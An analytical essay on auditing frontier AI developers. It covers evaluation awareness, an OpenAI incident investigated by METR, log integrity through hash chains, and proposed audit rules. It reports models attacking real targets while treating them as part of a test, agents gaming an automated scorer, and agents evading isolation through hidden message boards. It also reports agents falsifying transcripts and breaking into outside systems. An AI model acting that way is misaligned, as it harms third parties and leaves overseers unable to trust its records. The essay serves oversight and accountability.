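Developers could help by publishing how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. cheema (*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Running the same scenario with and without signs of a test would give such an estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the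 company believes.

### Bad behaviour still counts

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this mainly makes good results less credible. An auditor can still take misbehavior seriously when the model suspects a test, just as a failed fairness audit is believable even if the company controls the answers.

In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills at UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The incident is a strong argument against assuming that a model's test behaviour reveals little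 about real use if the model thinks everything is simulated and so has no reason to hold back. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

More realistic tests would make good results more credible, but auditors may have to keep making the tests harder to recognise as models improve. They could also rely less on staged tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators could then examine models during development and check whether the company's own monitoring covers everything its models do. Apollo has taken steps to become such an evaluator, so it would benefit from the arrangement. But its argument that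 testing a finished model comes too late for some risks is sound, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it.

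## An outside investigation at OpenAI and the reliability of logs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tried a brief version of what Apollo recommends when it let three outside researchers investigate a serious incident on its premises. They worked almost entirely from logs, so their report also shows how far an outsider can rely on them.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model that was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in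 on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

### Six days on site

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. The investigators were two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these terms:

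| | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Two days on site at first, then two more visits of two days each |
| Scope | Seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and a copy of the main message board |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| The model chiefly involved | No chance to query it |
| Money | No payment, but about $400,000 of free computing credit |
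| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |

The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh question, on whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, or how training had led to the behaviour. Agents had used improvised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

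The investigators had extensive access to records but not even black-box access to the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but could not rerun the test with one condition changed.

That limits the answer to the seventh question. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the required way, and the investigators think these tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's report found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22% (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This fits the investigators' explanation, but a proper test would have required giving the same model only solvable tasks.

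### What the transcripts showed

A transcript is the log of one agent's run, including its written reasoning, its actions and their results. The transcripts show that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the test's answers, as the usual account holds. Within hours of finding the message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way.

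The evidence for this motive is the agents' own reasoning, and a model's stated reasons do not always match the process behind its actions. In this case, the agents' actions were consistent with their stated reasons. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents spent nearly all their effort on convincing the scorer.

The records do not show why many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment around 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know which. A log of who or what stopped each run would probably have settled the question.

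For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. This made the sample a poor basis for estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out such gaps, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, picked by searching for contact with the message board.

The investigators then checked the board against the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, partly for technical reasons, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of what agents had done on the board during the main week.

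A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If the investigators had found all 100 messages, they could be 95% confident that the true share was above about 97%. If they had found 95, the 95% confidence interval would be about 89% to 98%. The check also starts from messages on one board, so it would miss agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found other channels but judged that these carried a small minority of the communication.

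Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity. Kahn goes further than METR, which estimated how much was missing from the investigators' data but not how much OpenAI had failed to keep.

### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at an average of one million, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators gave most of this work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

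METR describes these agents as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it drafted a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand but expect that other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but the team of three did not have that time.

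GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so some of the records it read came from its own copies. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked whether OpenAI had allowed the use of other developers' models, which the report does not make clear. Having a second model read a sample of the same transcripts would at least have shown how often the two models disagreed.

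Ten times as many investigators would still have needed about a year to read everything, but they could have read a random sample of passages themselves and used it to estimate the AI readers' error rate. Anyone reading the report could then judge how far to trust its figures.

### Independence on OpenAI's terms

One commenter in the same discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* said that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". OpenAI could redact the text and refuse future access or free computing credit to investigators whose work it disliked. Citing The New York Times, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) said in a letter of 9 September that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. Sen. Josh Hawley objected that the investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it, according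 to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

Other critics compared AI with older industries. According to Kahn, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, responds to the argument about trade secrets by noting that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies that make them also care about their intellectual property.

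OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, and readers have to trust the investigators on this. But OpenAI had agreed from the outset that the investigators could describe the investigation's scope and terms, and much of the criticism draws on that description.

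More damagingly, the investigators admitted in a footnote that METR's dependence on good relations with AI companies affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although they stand by its substantive claims. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR took no fee, but it needs companies to invite it again, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for their next contract.

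OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data when they found gaps. Its staff answered questions while still conducting their own investigation, and the investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent. The investigators appear to have been free to reach their own conclusions about the records they saw. But OpenAI set the dates, had the final say over the scope, and controlled which records they received.

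Kahn wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own work. New rules require some developers to undergo recurring audits, but a voluntary investigation like this one happens only if the company agrees.

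### Custody, retention and context

Even a complete log is weak evidence if the system it describes could have altered the log. Agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held the message board by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR considers it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Logs should therefore be written directly to a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

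An auditor also has to worry that the company controls the log. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they could not compare the files they received with the originals.

On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software that hosted an earlier message board, and this cleared the board's messages. OpenAI says it had preserved the old installation's storage the day before, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and no messages from the preceding ten days, which made up more than half of the agreed period. OpenAI assured them that nothing critical had happened in between.

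A log does not help an outsider who cannot obtain it. U.S. Rep. Casar's office complained to OpenAI that the company had failed to release logs he had requested. Some state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A reader who lacks context can misunderstand even an intact log. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The transcripts also contain long discussions of how the scorer would check the agents' methods, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Nobody could have learned this from the transcripts alone. An auditor also needs the test's settings,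 the software versions, a list of who is who, and staff who can explain them.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those, and they validated their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Timestamps for every action would have saved that work and made the order of events more certain.

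People who receive warnings from logs need context as much as an auditor does. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI had the evidence before the attack on Hugging Face began, but the evidence had not reached anyone who understood it and could act on it.

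### A hash chain with three entries

A company can make later changes to a log visible with a hash chain. A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each entry carries the fingerprint of the entry before it:

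fingerprint of entry *n* = *H*(text of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Here *H* is the hash function. Suppose a log contains three entries. The fingerprints in the table are invented and only four characters long, while those from SHA-256, a common hash function, are usually written with 64.

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of the entry before | Its own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
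| 1 | 09:00, agent 12 starts its task | None | 7f3a |
| 2 | 09:04, agent 12 contacts an outside website | 7f3a | c81e |
| 3 | 09:07, agent 12 submits its answer | c81e | 25d9 |

If someone later changes "an outside website" to "an approved website", the second entry's fingerprint becomes, say, 90b4. The third entry still carries c81e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third entry would then follow one with the fingerprint 7f3a.

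Whoever controls the whole log could recalculate the third entry too, and the chain would look consistent again. But its last fingerprint would no longer be 25d9. An auditor who had received 25d9 at 09:07 would notice the difference, so the company must regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside. A year of hourly fingerprints would take up about half a megabyte. Entries made since the last delivery lack this protection, so a log of fast-moving agents needs deliveries every few seconds.

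The company need not reveal the log itself when it sends a fingerprint. If the chain uses a separate fingerprint of each entry's text, the company can later black out a confidential entry without breaking the chain, and the auditor can see exactly how many entries it has withheld. (The company should add a random number to each text first, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short entry and check the guess against its fingerprint.)

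Fingerprints sent out during the test would have let the investigators check that the transcripts were the ones OpenAI had originally stored. If the chain had covered the message board as well, they could have checked whether anyone had altered the board before 20 July.

### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable, but it does not show whether the log is complete or accurate. If agent 12 also contacted another agent at 09:05 and nothing recorded it, the three entries would still form an unbroken chain. The chain would also be unbroken if the second entry had named the wrong website from the start, because its fingerprint would match the false text. A broken chain shows that something has changed but does not reveal the original text, so the company also needs a backup copy.

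Gaps in a log are easier to notice if the logging software writes an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened. To find missing or false entries, an auditor usually needs a second record from a different source, as the investigators had when they traced messages back to transcripts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. OpenAI did not control that log, although the agents had broken into some systems at the company that kept it.

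Records held by third parties can also reveal an incident that a company has not disclosed. In late August, two researchers searching the open web found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki for programmers and traced them to OpenAI agents, which had used the site as a message board in May. The Next Web reports that OpenAI officials had known of this for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. The researchers needed no access to OpenAI because the wiki kept its own edit history. When agents stay inside a company's network, the company's logs may be the only record of what they did.

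## Audit rules for the developers of the most advanced models

The investigators could examine OpenAI's records only because the company invited them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers of advanced AI models to hire an outside auditor every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors sooner, and a bill in Congress would go further than either. No audit under any of these rules appears to have started, so for now they can be judged only by their wording.

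### What Illinois will require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. (Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need almost four months.) Developers of these models need an audit only if they and their affiliated companies had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a start-up that spends billions of dollars on training but sells little is exempt from the audit.

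These large developers must publish a safety plan, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", what it does about such risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover the harm done by a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice.

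The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, describe any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Beyond the plan, this part also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably check whether a company's published safety claims are true.

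The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. It also does not expressly ban auditors from doing other paid work for the same client, whereas the EU does ban this for platform auditors. Unless a court treats consulting fees as a "financial interest", a firm that helped to write a company's safety plan could audit it the next year, as long as its report disclosed the conflict.

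Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. This gives them access to documents, but the Act does not mention interviews with staff, and it is unclear whether "materials" includes the model. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises, and may forbid them to take notes or keep copies.

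Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with confidential passages blacked out. It must justify the redactions. The state's attorney general, who enforces the Act, also gets the redacted copy and has no express right to read the rest. The European Commission, in contrast, receives platform audits in full.

The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, and the 30 days begin only when the report arrives. The first reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

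Illinois improves on New York City's hiring law in two ways. From January 2027, large developers must register with the state, which will publish the list so that outsiders know which audits to expect. A bad audit result can also lead to penalties, because a developer that breaks its own safety plan breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, equal to 0.2% and 0.6% of the minimum revenue that triggers the audit requirement.

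Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of developers of the most advanced AI models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York State also make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law firm Cooley notes that neither requires an independent audit.

### A company that follows its plan and a model that is unsafe

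Suppose a developer commits in its plan to ask each new model 500 questions about making biological weapons, and to release the model only if it answers fewer than 1% of them. The model answers two, or 0.4%, and the safety committee approves the release. An auditor finds the 500 questions, the two answers and the committee's signatures. The developer has followed its plan, so it passes the audit.

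But users can rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt has the same 0.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.996^500 = 0.87

A program could make 500 attempts in an afternoon. An auditor who had to judge whether the model was safe to release would fail it, because the plan measured only single attempts and so left out the danger from repeated ones.

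Under the Illinois Act, the auditor applies a standard that the client wrote, as with Meta's definition of "frequently". The Act lists the subjects a plan must cover but doesn't set how strict the plan must be, and the developer can change the plan. If the model had answered eight questions, or 1.6%, the company could have raised its limit to 2% and released the model anyway. It would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which might deter a company that cares about its reputation.

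There is still a good case for starting with audits of this kind. An auditor can establish whether a company ran its 500 questions, and a second auditor could check that finding. There is no agreed test yet for whether a model is safe, so a law that required auditors to certify safety might only lead them to sign confident statements without enough evidence.

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require both kinds of audit but assign them to different auditors.

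| | Compliance audit | Independent assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer followed its own plan | Whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough |
| Who may do it | Any competent party without a financial interest | An organisation with a federal licence |
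| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time |

The spending test would cover many of the start-ups that Illinois's rules do not. Both kinds of auditor would have access to staff, systems and documents, and an assessor would have to state in its report any important limits on what it could see.

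Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In the simplest case, with *B* for the yearly benefits, *p* for the yearly probability of a catastrophe and *D* for the damage it would do, the model passes if:

*B* > *p* × *D*

Suppose that a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model then passes if *p* is below 2%. One honest assessor might estimate *p* at 0.1% and another at 5%, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show who is right. By the formula for zero failures, showing with 95% confidence that *p* was below 2% would take about 150 years of using the same model in the same way without a catastrophe. Assessors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and of how easily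 people get around its safeguards.

The bill gives assessors some reason to be careful. The Commerce Department must revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. If an assessor learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who could order the company to stop using the model.

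But the bill also protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few firms would accept the work without some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for careless work. The developer would also still choose and pay its assessor, an arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat less truthful.

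The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, including a Republican and a Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It takes up part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on the bill and, because of the attack on Hugging Face, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

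House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. If Congress eventually requires audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, the state can let developers comply with the federal rules instead.

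### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to test whether those controls work. A committee of independent board members is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

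| Date | What each company will do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors will start up to a month before the companies have the standards they will be audited against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish, and none of the dated commitments is to publish their findings. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the meeting in The Jerusalem Post, names no auditor for any of the six companies.

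According to the White House statement, each company will hire its auditor "to monitor model safety". If this means watching the models day to day, the auditor will be operating one of the company's controls, and someone else would need to check whether that control works.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a more basic gap in the accord, which does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She calls for standards on all of these (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the gap is real. OpenAI could hire a team with full access for six months, Meta could hire one for a two-day document review, and both would have met the December deadline with audits of very different quality.

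The accord's main advantage is speed, because its auditors should be at work a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. If the companies publish the results, lawmakers can see which kinds of audit found problems.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies, which helps distinguish thorough audits from superficial ones. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word.

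| Level | What the auditor does | What could still escape the auditor | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Examines mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | A bad internal test result that the company never mentions | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Records that the company has falsified consistently | The recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
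| 3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, across the company's systems and procedures | A well-prepared deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Dangers that the company itself does not know about | Not yet feasible |

The examples of what could escape are inferences from the definitions rather than part of the proposal.

Level 2 differs from level 1 in scope as well as in access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including models that it uses only internally, because a model can do harm without reaching customers. In July, the unreleased model that OpenAI was testing did so. An auditor examining only released products would have had no reason to look at it.

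Level 4 would probably require techniques such as cryptographic proofs that the audited model is the one in use, along with logs that the company cannot rewrite. Even an audit at this level would establish only that the company was honest. The levels measure how much an auditor depends on the company, but the model may be opaque to both of them. If a language model has picked up a hidden aim that its developer has not discovered, an honest developer will truthfully tell the auditor that it knows of none.

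The levels are also easy to misread. An auditor can conclude from a level 2 audit that a company is doing badly, so customers who see "audited at level 2" still have to read the conclusion to learn how the company did. Companies will be tempted to leave that conclusion out of their marketing.

Brundage and colleagues cover a much wider range of harm than Illinois does. Besides misuse and models that pursue the wrong goal, they include theft of models and user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if the proposal were adopted.

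### How long a finding lasts

An audit of a model can be out of date within days, because the developer may change the model, the software around it or the instructions it receives. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They recommend that auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as how the company makes decisions, at regular intervals, and carry out a separate review after each major release or serious incident. Automated checks would run continuously on things that change quickly, such as the model's answers and settings.

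The Illinois Act requires only a yearly audit. If an auditor signs a report in March and the company replaces the model in May, nobody has to audit the new model until the following year. The company must publish its own summary of the new model's risks at release, but no outsider has to check it then. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the three speeds because it would also let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

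Some commercial audits are already more frequent. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC that combines a standard examination of a client's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

### An auditor of auditors

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an audit was thorough, because much of the evidence is confidential. Financial auditing has the same problem. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, and reviews a selection of past audits to see whether the evidence supported the conclusions. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed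 companies.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the body's standards. They also propose accreditation in tiers and specialities, so a firm might qualify to test a model's hacking skills but not its knowledge of biology.

Illinois requires auditors to show "demonstrated competence" but does not license them, and the developer hiring an auditor is the first to judge that competence. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license assessors, but would not require a licence for the simpler compliance audits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many assessors there were and how independent they were.

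An inspector can reopen an audit only if the evidence still exists. The FRONTIER Act would make assessors keep the material behind each report for at least five years. But in Illinois, if a developer forbids its auditor to copy or keep anything, an inspector who arrives two years later may find only the report. To prevent this, the developer could keep the evidence on its premises and let the auditor take away a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each document, so that an inspector could later check that nothing had changed.

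### Too few auditors

Developers may struggle to find qualified auditors. When Illinois lawmakers passed the Act, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* said the field had roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, and about 13 months of that remain.

If ten developers qualified and each audit took eight specialists three months, the audits would require only 20 years of work in total. But the duty begins on the same day for every developer that already qualifies, and if all ten audits started at once, they would require 80 specialists. Few people can judge whether a safety test for a leading model is any good, and many of them work for the companies that need the audits.

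Auditors can partly solve this by working in teams. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while accountants and similar professionals know how to test controls and evidence, and that neither group can assess everything. The Illinois Act lets an audit firm contract with technical specialists, and the FRONTIER Act would let an assessor subcontract parts of the work if it remained responsible for the whole.

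Independence rules make the shortage of qualified auditors worse. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. This is sensible, but it temporarily excludes the people who know most about how the companies work. To allow for a shortage, the FRONTIER Act would make its assessments compulsory only a year after the Commerce Department had licensed the first assessor able to take on a client. This avoids a rush of unqualified auditors, but the strictest part of the bill would have no effect until somebody chose to apply for a licence and qualified.

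### Secrets, false comfort and cost

Each auditor with access to a developer's secrets could leak them or be hacked. The usual reply is that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it for them. The summaries would need checking, since the AI agents that read transcripts for METR made frequent mistakes.

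The strength of this objection depends on what the auditor wants to see. A stolen copy of a model's parameters could be worth billions of dollars, and the thief could remove the model's safeguards. Leaked minutes of a safety committee would be much less dangerous. Illinois lets developers apply the same restrictions to both, while the FRONTIER Act would require restrictions on assessors to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored".

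A favourable audit might also make people trust a model more than they should. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow audit for a broad endorsement, and critics see the same problem in New York's hiring audits. A clear statement of scope helps only those who read it. In Illinois the risk is greatest for compliance audits, because a headline such as "company passes independent safety audit" would be accurate enough to print even in the example of the 500 questions. The Act could reduce this risk by requiring the published summary to state in its first sentence that the auditor did not judge whether the models were safe.

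Audit costs matter less for these developers than for most companies. Even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest developer that Illinois covers only 1% of its revenue. Desai worries more about smaller companies, which could lose customers if buyers came to expect audits that only the largest could afford. Desai argues that the requirements should match the risk.

The legal risk may be harder to bear. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in court. It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. Showing these communications to an outsider can end that protection, so a company that includes its lawyers in its frankest safety discussions would have a reason to withhold records of them from the auditor.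 It could argue that the auditor's right under the Act to "reasonably necessary" materials does not cover those records. The auditor should at least list in the report every category of document that the company withheld on these grounds.
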